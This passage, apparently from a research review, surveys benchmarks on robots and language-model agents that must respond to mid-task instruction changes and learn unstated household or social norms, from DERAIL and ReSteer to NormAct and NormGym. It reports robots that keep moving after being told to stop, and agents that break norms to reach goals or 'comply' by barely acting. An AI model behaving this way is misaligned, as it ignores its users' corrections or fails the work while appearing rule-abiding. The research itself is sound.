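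They then collected recordings in which one instruction requires different movements in different scenes. With the same number of recordings (400), a real robot's success with objects in unfamiliar positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40. The robot also had to see which movement the scene required. In an early attempt in simulation, they mirrored the scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

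## Tests in which the instruction or the rules change partway

In the kitchen example, the owner calls "stop" while the robot is on its way to the drawer. Tests that remove or replace an instruction before the robot moves can't show whether it would obey her. Some researchers have therefore changed the request partway through a task. A few have also changed the rules an agent works under, sometimes without announcing it.

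### Giving a new task to a robot that has already started

*DERAIL* (2026) describes a test on LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks that share one scene. The robot starts on one task, and after a set number of steps its instruction changes to another of the ten. The robot succeeds only if it completes the second task within 300 steps of the change. The researchers ran all 90 ordered pairs of tasks at each switching time. The latest switch in the main test comes after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds of movement.

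To make sure the robot wasn't just finishing an old chunk of movements, the researchers discarded the rest of the chunk at the switch and cleared whatever the policy had stored about earlier steps.

They built a second test in CALVIN, another simulator, with three coloured blocks and a button on a table. Each run starts from a saved state in which the arm is partway to one object, and the only instruction the policy receives is for a different one. The researchers grouped these runs by how far the arm had got, on a scale of 30 steps. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each policy completed the new task. Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA are world action models.

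| Policy | LIBERO, step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 | CALVIN, steps 9–15 | Steps 15–21 | Steps 21–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 | 22.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 72.2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 13.3 | 22.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 | 25.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

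π0.5 completes 98% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks when nobody interrupts it. Its success rate is 90.0% if the switch comes after half a second, and 34.4% if it comes after 1.25 seconds. In further runs with a switch after three seconds, it was 17.8%. On CALVIN, π0.5 completed only 5.8% of the new tasks from the middle range of positions and almost none from the last.

In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness on LIBERO-Goal. They call a policy steerable if it can take up a new instruction from any point in a task. They switched instructions at many points and ran each combination of switch point and new instruction ten times. On average, π0.5 completed the new task 40% of the time, a VLA called MolmoACT 30%, and OpenVLA-OFT 25%. Each succeeds on more than 90% of the same tasks when it does them one at a time.

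*DERAIL* switched instructions during live CALVIN runs, and in most failures the robot completed no task at all. In the rest, it completed a task other than the one requested, which accounted for 14.6% of π0.5's failures and 17.0% of π0's. For π0, this share rose from zero at the earliest switches to 31.4% at the latest. By contrast, when Fang and colleagues asked for an unusual task from the start, the robots usually did the familiar one from beginning to end.

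### Why the robot carries on

A robot that gets stuck between two blocks might still be drawn to the first, or it might be trying to reach the second from a position where it has never practised doing so. Training on ordinary recordings, which contain no midway changes, could cause either problem.

An order to stop helps to separate these explanations, since standing still takes no skill. *DERAIL* fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 100 short recordings of a motionless robot with the instruction "remain still", mixed with ordinary demonstrations. The robot then started each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and was given that instruction at one of five moments. Over the next 20 steps, the length of the training examples, the gripper travelled 7.85 cm on average. Over 100 steps it travelled 41.29 cm, and in all 50 runs it finished more than 10 cm from its position when the instruction was given. When the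 gripper was already near an object, the robot often continued towards a grasp. A control in which the robot is given the instruction before it starts a task would make the result stronger, because it would show how well the policy had learned the phrase.

Another experiment tested which part of the image keeps the robot moving. When OpenVLA-OFT was partway to a bowl, the researchers changed the instruction to "remain still", but the robot lifted the bowl in all 20 runs. It still did so in 17 runs when they masked everything in the images except the robot and the bowl, and in none when they froze the images at the robot's starting view. So the robot needed an up-to-date view of its gripper and the bowl, but hardly needed the rest of the kitchen. Raising the arm by 5 cm at the start also prevented every lift, and the arm drifted towards the positions it usually passes through when turning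 on the stove.

This pattern is bad for safety because an owner is most likely to shout "stop" when the gripper is about to close on something, which is also when the image most strongly biases the policy towards closing the gripper.

The new words reach the network. The researchers gave π0.5 four different instructions with the same camera image and measured how far apart the resulting internal states were. They did this at step 10 of a run towards a wine bottle and again at step 25, when the gripper was close to it. In the language backbone, the states for the requested objects were 95% as far apart at step 25 as at step 10. In the action expert, they were only 16% as far apart as at step 10 after the first of ten refining passes, and 19% after the last. The detailed comparison uses a single run, although a second showed the same pattern. The result agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding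 that a network can represent the requested object while the robot reaches for another.

### Steering away from the old task

The remedy in *DERAIL*, Counterfactual Action Steering (CAS), is a relative of Counterfactual Action Guidance. It also exaggerates the effect of the instruction, but it compares the new instruction with the one for an interfering task instead of with a blank:

a_final = a_new + λ Σ_h (1/d_h)(a_new − a_h).

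Here a_new is the movement the policy predicts for the new instruction, and a_h is the movement it would predict from the same image for another task h. The sum covers the tasks whose demonstrated paths pass close to the gripper, and d_h is the average distance from the gripper to the nearest recorded points on task h's paths. The closer the gripper is to those paths, the more strongly the formula shifts the movement away from task h. The constant λ sets the overall strength of this shift.

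Suppose again that the stove is to the gripper's right and the drawer to its left. The policy would move the gripper 4 cm to the right when told to use the drawer and 16 cm to the right when told to use the stove, so the drawer movement ends 12 cm further left. If λ is 0.03 and the gripper is 0.06 metres from the usual path to the stove, the formula adds half of that difference, 6 cm to the left, to the drawer movement. The gripper then moves 2 cm to the left, towards the drawer.

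On CALVIN, CAS raised π0.5's success rate from 23.3% to 77.1% when the instruction changed in the earliest range, and from 5.8% to 54.6% in the middle range. It helped less when the robot had gone furthest before the change. The rate reached only 14.2% in the last CALVIN range, and rose from 34.4% to 44.4% at the latest LIBERO switch. This makes sense, because CAS can only enlarge existing differences between the movements that different instructions produce. The researchers found that in some states close to an object, all the instructions produced nearly the same movement. On a real arm told to pick up a red block and then a blue one, or the reverse, CAS raised π0's successes from 22 to 52 out of 80.

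The policy's network does not change, so it would be generous to call this adaptation by the policy. A program around the network needs information about the change of instruction, the other tasks possible in the scene, and where the arm usually travels in each. A simpler version needs only the old instruction. With π0 in the middle CALVIN range, it raised success from 6.7% to 35.4%, compared with 45.4% for the full method.

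However, fine-tuning can teach the policy to behave this way without steering. The researchers collected runs in which CAS had led to success, fine-tuned π0.5 on the movements after the switch, and then turned CAS off. Success in the earliest CALVIN range rose from 23.3% to 57.1%. Fine-tuning on the same number of successful runs collected without CAS raised it only to 32.5%. The policy fine-tuned on CAS runs also improved on switches that came later than any in its new training data, reaching 23.8% success in the middle range.

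### Training on changes of mind

ReSteer addresses the gap in the recordings. Chen, Tian and colleagues divide each task into stages: before the grasp, carrying, and placing. They take a moment from one task, find a moment at the same stage of another task, and generate a short movement that connects the two. The robot then finishes the second task under the second instruction. As a result, the training data include two continuations from the same position, each paired with its own instruction.

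There are too many possible switches to generate all of them, so the method looks for positions where the instruction has little influence. At a given position s, it estimates

I(A; L | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | s, L),

the uncertainty about the next movement when the instruction is unknown, minus the uncertainty that remains once it is known. If the result is near zero, the policy does much the same whatever anyone says. Across several models and training methods, this measure had a correlation of 0.74 with success after a switch. A high value is no guarantee, because a policy may respond to new words with the wrong movement.

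In simulation, ReSteer improved success after a switch in instructions by about ten percentage points. The effect was larger in a real kitchen set-up with a bowl, a tea bag, a drawer and an oven. The general version of π0.5 succeeded at 7% of the switches there. After fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, it succeeded at 90% of the single tasks but only 33% of the switches. With ReSteer's data, it succeeded at 85% of the single tasks and 73% of the switches. The gains came in switches made before the robot had grasped anything. When the instruction changed while the robot was carrying the bowl, the fine-tuned policy and the ReSteer policy both succeeded 80% of the time.

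Here the policy itself adapts, since it receives only images and the new instruction. It may still have learned only a narrow skill, because the robot practised switching between the same few tasks the researchers tested. It is uncertain whether the robot would drop one of them for a task it had never practised switching to.

### Going back before starting again

*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) works around the policy's weakness without correcting it. A general-purpose model, by default Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, monitors the robot and writes a new instruction when the user changes her request. The robot first executes its past commands in reverse, with the gripper open, to return to a familiar position. The policy then follows the new instruction from there.

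The task changed after the robot had executed three chunks of movement. Fast-WAM, a world action model that had been fine-tuned for another part of the system, completed the new task in 7% of runs without retracing and 91% with it. Cosmos Policy, used without further training, went from 20% to 100%. When the user corrected only the object ("the milk, not the butter"), Fast-WAM succeeded in 71% of runs and Cosmos Policy in 47% without retracing, and both succeeded in every run with it.

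The watching model can also detect a mistake that nobody points out. In some runs, the robot received the wrong task from the start, and only the watching model had the task the user wanted. The policies never completed the right task alone, but they did so in 96% and 100% of runs with the whole system.

In RoboThink, then, only the system as a whole adapts. Its policy just carries out a plain instruction from a position it knows. This hardly matters to an owner who wants the milk, apart from the wait of about eight seconds each time the robot consults the other model.

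Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Causeway*, come somewhere between these approaches. They use the term "task island" for a position from which a robot can't do a task it can do from elsewhere. Their method alters the network's internal activity so that the policy itself moves the robot back to a usable position, without retraining. It raised post-switch success on LIBERO-Goal from 3–26% to 47–65%, depending on the model. An earlier system, *SwitchVLA* (2025), trained a single policy that could also roll back, but it relied on contact with objects to judge how far a task had progressed.

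The same instruction works after the arm retraces its path, which suggests that many failures after a switch depend on where the arm is. The reason is unclear, because retracing both returns the robot to a starting point it has practised from and removes the sight of the gripper next to the old object. The order to remain still is better evidence that this sight matters on its own.

The robot also retraces its path whatever the reason for the change. If the owner prefers the drawer because the bowl is plastic, the robot could carry the bowl straight there. If a child has reached in behind the arm, going back is the most dangerous option. Since the routine opens the gripper, a robot already holding the bowl would presumably drop it. The word "stop" or "drawer" alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but a model monitoring the scene could if it used its visual input to choose between freezing,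 going back and going on.

*CIRRA* (2026) introduces CHIRP, a text-based benchmark in which new requests arrive while a household robot is partway through a plan. The planner has to fit them in without repeating work or putting steps in an impossible order. The paper's method did this better than earlier methods. No robot moves in this benchmark, so it tests only the planner.

### When a rule changes and nobody announces it

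Unlike an instruction, a household norm can change without anyone telling the robot. To adapt, the robot has to notice the change, stop following the old norm, and start following the new one, and it may fail at any of these steps.

Models now do well when the new rule is written down. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday situations between people and household robots, includes a check that reversed the house rules and the scoring in 11 episodes. Of 57 cases that models had passed under the original rules, they passed 56 under the reversed rules. In the other, the model used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory. The reversal came between runs, so the models had no earlier experience in the house to overcome. They did show that they could adopt a stated rule even when its opposite had also been a rule for the same situation.

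Whether an agent notices an unannounced change depends partly on how likely it thinks changes are. Suppose the lodger may at some point give up his drawer for general use, and the robot sees other people open it. He objects four times out of five while the drawer is private and never objects after it becomes shared, so an opening without an objection is five times as likely if the drawer is shared.

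Let p be the robot's probability that the drawer is now shared, and h the probability it assigns to the rule changing between observations. Before each observation, p rises to p + (1 − p)h, because the rule might have changed since the last one. After the drawer is opened without objection, the odds p/(1 − p) increase fivefold.

A robot that starts out certain that the drawer is private, and sets h at 5%, puts the probability that this has changed at 21% after one such opening, 62% after two and 90% after three. If it sets h at 0.01%, three openings raise the probability only to 1.5%, and it takes six to pass 50%. If it sets h at zero, no number of openings will change its estimate, because it attributes each one to a lapse. A high value is no better, because with h at 30%, a single opening that the lodger happened to overlook would raise the probability to 68%.

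Even after the robot notices a change, it may be right to keep following the old rule for a while. If opening a private drawer is four times as bad as needlessly avoiding a shared one, the robot should not open the drawer until p is above 80%. With h at 5%, it would suspect a change after the second opening and act on it after the third. A tester who only watched its behaviour might mistake this caution for a failure to notice.

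An agent that knows the reason for a rule can use evidence that other agents would miss. Suppose the robot sees the lodger carry all his letters out of the drawer. He is perhaps 200 times as likely to do this if he is giving up the drawer as if he is keeping it. With h at 5%, this observation raises p to 91%. A robot that knew only the words "don't open the drawer" would have no reason to connect the letters with the rule.

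### Rules that an obedient agent never tests

Another reason lifted prohibitions are hard to notice is that a robot that never opens the drawer doesn't find out what would happen if it did. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, studied a simple version of this in grid worlds, where agents learned from rewards how to reach a goal. At first, stepping on lava ended the attempt with a penalty. Later the lava became safe and offered a shortcut, but looked the same.

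When Balloch made harmful lava safe, which opened a shortcut, one learning agent, Dreamer, never found it. Dreamer did adapt fully to the opposite change, in which safe lava became harmful. The harmful lava lay on Dreamer's route and penalised it at once, whereas Dreamer had to step on the lava again to discover that it had become safe. Other agents did find the shortcut, including Balloch's own, which learns explicit rules about its world and updates them when a prediction fails. Exploring a forbidden action is harmless in a grid world, but a robot in somebody's home would do better to ask.

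*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice unannounced changes in a hidden rule. The agents, which are not robots, read cases from fields such as healthcare and manufacturing and choose one of four actions, from the mildest intervention to the strongest. The rule determines the best action from a few of the facts listed in each case. Partway through, one of these facts stops mattering, another fact takes its place, and a third begins to count in the opposite direction. The agents can try out invented cases whenever they like, and they see how well their choices scored.

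Six of the eight models had learned enough of the first rule for the change to lower their scores, which fell by an average of 26.9 points immediately afterward. By the end, their scores were still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their earlier level. The researchers also asked the agents to describe the rule before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were the same in 36.3% of the episodes where they could be compared.

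The agents were more likely to miss the reversal than the replacement. In 17.7% of episodes they fully identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in only 4.1%. A household robot, for example, might learn not to clean the lodger's room while he is in. If he later wants to be there when it cleans, his presence still matters but now counts in favour of cleaning. Judging by these results, that change might be harder for a robot to learn than a new rule about the time of day. Wang, Lai and colleagues suggest that agents have difficulty revising what they believe about a familiar fact. The scoring may also contribute, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after the change.

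Forcing the agents to try out more cases lowered their scores by two points on average, but letting them keep earlier cases in view raised scores by 9.4 points. Agents that went back to cases they had tried before the change were more likely to recognise what had changed. This makes sense because a different result for the same case is direct evidence of a new rule. The eight models tested didn't include the strongest available, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the best current planners may do better.

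### Agents whose attitude to norms a person can reset

A person can decide when the agent should treat norms differently, so that the agent doesn't have to notice this itself. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built software agents that use logic to plan from written norms. A norm might be that the agent must not collect silver unless it already has gold. A human controller sets the agent to one of three modes and can change the mode while the agent carries out its plan. In the safe mode, the agent follows every norm and prefers actions that the norms explicitly permit. In the normal mode, it also follows every norm but prefers short plans. In the risky mode, it disregards norms but doesn't set out to break them.

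In one example, a simulated mining robot has to fetch gold, silver and iron, in that order, from a grid of nine locations. In safe mode it may enter only low-risk locations, and its plan takes 14 steps. In normal mode it may also enter medium-risk locations, and its plan takes 12 steps. In risky mode it may go anywhere, and it collects the silver first and finishes in seven steps. In another run, the controller changes the mode from safe to normal after the robot collects the gold, and to risky after it collects the silver, and the robot finishes in ten steps.

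When the mode changes, the agent makes a new plan from that moment. It judges its earlier actions by the mode that applied at the time, much as new laws usually don't apply to past conduct. It doesn't know in advance that its mode may change.

These agents drop old constraints immediately and completely, which the VLAs in the switching tests fail to do with old tasks. This is possible because the agents' norms are separate statements that a planner checks, while a VLA's habits are spread through its weights. But the agents rely on the controller to notice when a change is needed, and the modes are coarse. Glaze and Inclezan suggest that a controller might choose the risky mode during an urgent rescue. The emergency might justify crossing dangerous ground, but the risky mode also frees the robot from the rule about the order of the ores, even if that rule has nothing to do with the rescue.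 An agent that understood why each norm existed could suspend only the ones that the emergency outweighed.

### Whether training an agent once can be enough

Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*, argue that better training before delivery can't solve this problem. Developers train an agent on a fixed collection of data, which captures how people behaved at one time, but workplaces keep changing as people, tools and tasks affect one another. Kuehn and colleagues therefore call current agents "stagnant", and think that even an agent that suits a workplace on the first day will gradually stop fitting in.

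A 1992 study found that doctors making decisions about patients drew on the handwriting, wear and other marks on the paper record cards kept on hospital beds. Nobody had designed the marks to carry information, and their use developed along with the hospital's routines. A robot trained only on the official procedure would miss all of this. If its developers also recorded the local practice, the recording would eventually be out of date.

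Kuehn and colleagues also warn that the mismatch may disappear because people adapt to a robot that can't adapt to them. They call this "steamrolling", and fear that it will make many different workplaces resemble whatever the robots were trained on. They want agents that "co-exist" with people, meaning that each influences the other over a long period and neither would be better off without the interaction. They think people often discover what they want from a robot by living with it, so developers can't collect those wishes in advance.

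The essay reports no experiment, and the weakest step in its argument is from fixed training to fixed behaviour, because a model can follow a rule it first meets in its prompt, as the *LUDIUS* models did, without any change to its weights. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) says that household robots must keep track of people's preferences, unfinished jobs and past failures from one task to the next, and allows that some of the abilities they need may lie outside the model's weights. A planner with a good memory could record that the lodger has given up his drawer and act accordingly for months.

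Such a memory helps only with changes that the robot notices and can put into a form its planner uses. Kuehn and colleagues have a stronger case where the practice is tacit, like the marks on the record cards, or concerns how to move. A VLA that doesn't respond properly to a new sentence won't handle a bowl differently just because its planner has written a note. Existing benchmarks can't show how much memory would help, since most of them reset the scene after every task. *Embodied Agents Take Control* concludes that even high success in such tests doesn't show that a robot could keep working in a home where routines change, and calls for tests of successive tasks without a reset.

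Continual learning would bring its own risks. Kuehn and colleagues concede that malicious users could manipulate an agent they can shape, and they want agents to recognise harmful behaviour. Careless behaviour could also mislead a robot. If it learned its norms by watching the household, it might see guests open the lodger's drawer whenever he is out and learn to do the same.

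## Tests of norms that nobody states

A robot that learns by watching a household has to work out which behaviors follow rules and which are habits or lapses. This is hardest for rules that exist in only one house, such as which hook the blue mug hangs on. Other norms, such as not going through someone's letters, are so widespread that they appear in any large model's training data, so the robot only has to recognize that they apply to what it is doing. Researchers have built separate tests for learning unfamiliar norms and for recognizing when familiar ones apply.

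### Noticing that a familiar norm applies

Most earlier tests consist of direct questions about norms. EgoNormia, from 2025, bases its questions on video filmed from a person's point of view. Researchers have also collected norms for models to look up. NormBank, from 2023, has over 150,000 entries, each labelling a behaviour in some setting as taboo, expected or normal. But a question about a norm reveals that a norm is at stake, which a robot isn't told when it fetches a toy.

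Zhao, Song and colleagues removed the warning in *NormAct* (June 2026), a benchmark of 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven kinds of errand. In every scene, a planner can reach its goal either by a route that keeps a common norm or by one that breaks it. For example, when asked to go to a bin across the road, it can use the crossing or walk straight over. Other errands involve picking up a parcel where people are queueing, mopping a floor with a shared mop, and finding a friend's ball that is in someone else's bedroom.

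The planner sees the scene from its own position, with the objects numbered, and picks from a fixed list of high-level actions such as walking to something, taking it, speaking to someone or waiting. It also writes its reasoning, but only its actions count, so a planner that writes that politeness matters and then jumps the queue has broken the norm.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted all 550 scenes. They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, kept the norm in 24.7% and did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome was to reach the goal but break the norm, which happened in 779 of the 1,650 trials.

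Zhao and colleagues then repeated the scenes with hints. A broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised the rate of following the norm to 43.9%. Stating the rule itself raised it to 63.8%. The planners could therefore often follow norms with a hint that they hadn't followed unprompted.

Stating the rule helped more on some errands than on others. Without a hint, no planner put the mop back or washed a used bowl, although they completed those errands in over 60% of trials. Both norms require one more action after the errand, but a trial ends as soon as the planner judges the errand finished. A planner that considers only the errand will therefore always stop too early. Stating the rule raised compliance from zero to 50.0% for the mop and 42.7% for the bowl, and from 0.7% to 71.3% for staying out of the bedroom. It made almost no difference at the road, where planners used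 the crossing in 37.3% of trials without a hint and 38.7% when told to use it. Planners may have had trouble steering along the right path there.

### Why scene facts helped more than general rules

Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro several other kinds of hint to find out what the planners were missing. The table shows the results as percentages of the 550 scenes.

| Hint | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
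|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five general norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| Broad reminder | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Text from a small trained model | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Description of relevant facts in the scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The rule itself | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

Retrieved norms hardly helped, while a description of the scene that mentioned no rule tripled the rate of compliance. Gemini had probably already learned the norms, since even a vague reminder doubled its compliance, but it often failed to connect a norm with what the camera showed. An entry from NormBank might list jumping a queue as taboo, but the planner still has to recognize that the people near the counter are a queue. The description mentioned the line of people, and the planner had to supply the norm.

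But the comparison exaggerates this difference. People who knew the relevant norm wrote the descriptions, and their choice to mention the queue, out of everything visible, is a hint that it matters. The description for the bedroom errand even says that the planner needs to consider whether to go in. Also, nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant to the scene, so the search may have failed.

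The hints in the fourth row came from a small model that Zhao and colleagues trained to write them from the scene and the errand. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. When they withheld the picture from this model, Gemini's rate of achieving both aims fell from 46.0% to 15.8%, so the hints depended on the scene. But the training pictures covered the same eleven kinds of errand, so the model might not identify a twelfth norm.

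A planner can also receive the right norm in a hint and fail to act on it. In the bedroom errand, 94% of the hints identified the norm, but Gemini both found the ball and followed the norm in only 16% of trials.

### Keeping the norm but failing the errand

As the hints became clearer, the planners failed for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the failures by cause. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials without a hint to 32.8% with the broad reminder and 12.5% with the rule stated. Trials in which the planner sacrificed either the norm or the goal to achieve the other rose from 6.8% without a hint to 18.0% with the reminder and 21.9% with the rule.

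These labels are rough, because a human reviewer disagreed with about one in five of a sample. But the scores show the same pattern. The planner kept the norm but failed the errand in 4.4% of trials without a hint, 9.4% with the reminder and 13.2% with the rule. These figures are the share of trials that kept the norm minus the share that achieved both aims.

This is to be expected, because a planner that overlooks a norm has nothing to weigh against its goal. Once it takes the norm into account, it has to satisfy both, and the simplest way to avoid breaking a rule is to do less. In one errand, where the planner is thirsty in a friend's house, planners told not to touch other people's belongings without permission kept the norm in every trial but also reached the goal in only 59.3%. The scoring counts this norm as kept as long as the planner takes nothing, so a planner that stands still is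 scored as complying.

Knowing the reason for the norm would help here. The drinks are off limits because their owner hasn't offered them, so asking him removes the objection and could get the planner a drink. However, a planner that asks may just have learned that asking is polite. NormAct can't distinguish this from understanding the reason, because it has no scenes in which a rule seems to apply but the reason for it doesn't, such as a line of people waiting for a different counter.

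### Why researchers invent pointless rules

A planner could do well on NormAct by recalling norms from its training texts. Learning norms this way is risky because the texts may be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of a robot that learns from children's stories and might pick up outdated ideas about parenting. Texts also can't cover the customs of a particular household. Researchers make up a norm to test whether a model can learn one it hasn't read about. Arbitrary rules are the hardest to guess.

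Real communities have many arbitrary rules too. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "important" if following it directly benefits someone else, as a speed limit does, and "silly" if it doesn't, as with many dress codes. They imagine an AI system learning to make arrows from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers, smoke the feathers as well as the shaft, and keep finished arrows warm. According to ethnographers, much of this doesn't make the arrows work better. A system that copied only the useful steps would make good arrows but break the community's rules. The Awá mock the one man who uses bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

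Such rules may help a group even though each one is useless by itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, people stay in a group only if they expect others to punish rule-breaking, and each silly rule gives them more chances to see whether others still punish it. Groups with many silly rules that took little effort were better at surviving when members wrongly suspected that enforcement had collapsed, and they broke up faster when it really had.

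Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied simulated agents that learned from rewards to gather berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to work, so the agents struggled to identify the cause. They learned to avoid the berry more easily when other agents could profit from punishing anyone who ate it. When a taboo on a harmless berry was added, the agents learned to punish violations and comply with the rules faster and more reliably. Köster and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that the extra rule would give agents more practice.

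### Learning a hidden norm in NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether AI agents can learn arbitrary norms by living among agents that follow them. A newcomer enters a café, shop or similar place laid out as a grid. The newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and can step in any of four directions or wait. A hidden norm applies to everyone there.

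The newcomer sees the whole state of the café, s_t, at each step t, but not the norm n*, which stays fixed. The norm assigns each move by an agent j the value w = 1 if it permits the move and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's sanction, meaning a visible reaction to a move that breaks the norm, is

ω_j = 1 − w(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where a_t stands for everyone's actions at that step. A sanctioned agent has a red X on it for one step. The newcomer i receives the reward

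R_i = R_task − λω_i.

Forbidden moves are physically possible, so the newcomer can't discover the norm just by testing where it can go. Each goal adds 10 points, each step subtracts 0.1 and each violation subtracts λ = 20. A direct route of 30 steps with one violation therefore scores 20 − 3 − 20 = −3 points, while a detour of 50 steps without a violation scores 20 − 5 = 15.

Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms in four families:

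- **Access** (12 norms) limits where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- **Procedure** (11 norms) limits how or when they may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination** (16 norms) sets the shape of a queue, which might have to zigzag.
- **Allocation** (11 norms) governs who gets what. Agents in orange shirts might have to sit in the top left.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, where it pursues its own goals and watches the others. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. At each step, the newcomer writes down what it believes the norm is. Li and colleagues then freeze the last belief and test it in three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar place. In each episode, the shortest route breaks the norm. The main score, joint success, requires the newcomer to reach both goals without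 violating the norm. The table shows the percentages for the café.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human participant per norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

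Most of the difficulty is in working out the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the norm, and Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals but often broke norms on the way. Models could usually apply a norm they had learned to unfamiliar places, where Opus 5 still scored 51.3%.

The human score of 88.0% counts only the best result for each norm, so it doesn't show that people are generally better at this. Li and colleagues scored it this way to check that the norms were learnable. Fifty people attempted two norms each, from a random selection of 25. If four people attempted each norm, and each had a 41% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88). The average participant could therefore have done worse than Opus 5.

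Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train simple networks from scratch, with a million steps of practice on each norm. Without penalties, one network reached all its goals. With penalties for violations and collisions, it reached 10.7% of them and waited on more than half of its steps. Its joint success rate was 8.0%. Like the planners in the thirsty-guest errand, it could avoid breaking rules by doing very little.

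### Learning mainly from one's own sanctions

The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after the models themselves were sanctioned, less after another agent was sanctioned, and hardly at all when others followed the norm. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps. After that, the models kept breaking norms and being sanctioned but learned little more.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a norm against moving within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves and nobody sanctioned them, but the model did not drop the inferred norm until it received a sanction. In NormGym every violation brings a sanction, so a single unsanctioned move was enough to refute the norm. Even assuming that only one violation in ten brings a sanction, the chance of all 173 going unpunished would be 0.9¹⁷³, or about one in 80 million.

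This matters because a robot that learns a rule only by being sanctioned has to break the rule first. In the lodger's case, it would have to expose his letters to find out that the drawer is private. People can avoid this by watching others. Most of Li and colleagues' participants said they had relied on doing so, or had relied equally on watching others and on their own violations. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* suggests that people can also learn how to punish by watching others do it.

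Some of the models' bias may come from how the test presents the evidence. According to the appendix on the prompts, sanctions against the model itself were described in text, while other agents' sanctions appeared as a red X in the picture. The model's memory of recent steps also recorded only its own sanctions. A fairer comparison would describe everyone's sanctions in the same way. But the presentation can't fully explain the 173 moves, because the memory included the other agents' positions over the last ten steps, which covered about 30 of those moves at a time.

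### What an ideal observer could learn by watching

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, show that an agent can learn norms without any sanctions. Their learner assumes that everyone else shares some set of norms while pursuing their own interests. It then looks for behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain. For each candidate norm ν, it updates its belief after seeing others take action a in state s:

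P(ν | a, s) ∝ π(a | s, ν) × P(ν).

The term π(a | s, ν) is how likely the action would be if people were following the norm.

Suppose the kitchen robot sees someone who needs a spoon walk past the lodger's drawer, which has spoons in it, to a drawer across the room. People might do this 95% of the time if the nearer drawer is private and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the robot starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the drawer is private, one such detour raises this to 20%, two to 54% and three to 85%. The robot gets this evidence without seeing anyone break a rule or be told off. The detour is informative because it takes extra effort. If the nearer drawer had no spoons in it, people would walk past it whether or not it was private, so the robot would learn nothing from seeing them do so.

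In a simulated orchard, the learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory. After 300 steps, it had identified an average of 83% of these norms from 68 candidates. But only 32% of the norms it inferred were among the five, so it had inferred roughly four real norms and nine extra ones.

Some of the extra norms followed logically from real ones, but others were mistakes. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely became very dirty, and the learner concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted. It also tended to miss a real norm that required farmers to pay cleaners, because the farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

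The speed of this learning isn't directly comparable with that of the language models in NormGym, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their learner a list of possible norms, while the language models have to think of the right rule themselves. But this difference doesn't explain why the language models learned so little from other agents' behaviour once they had a hypothesis to check.

### Telling a norm from a habit

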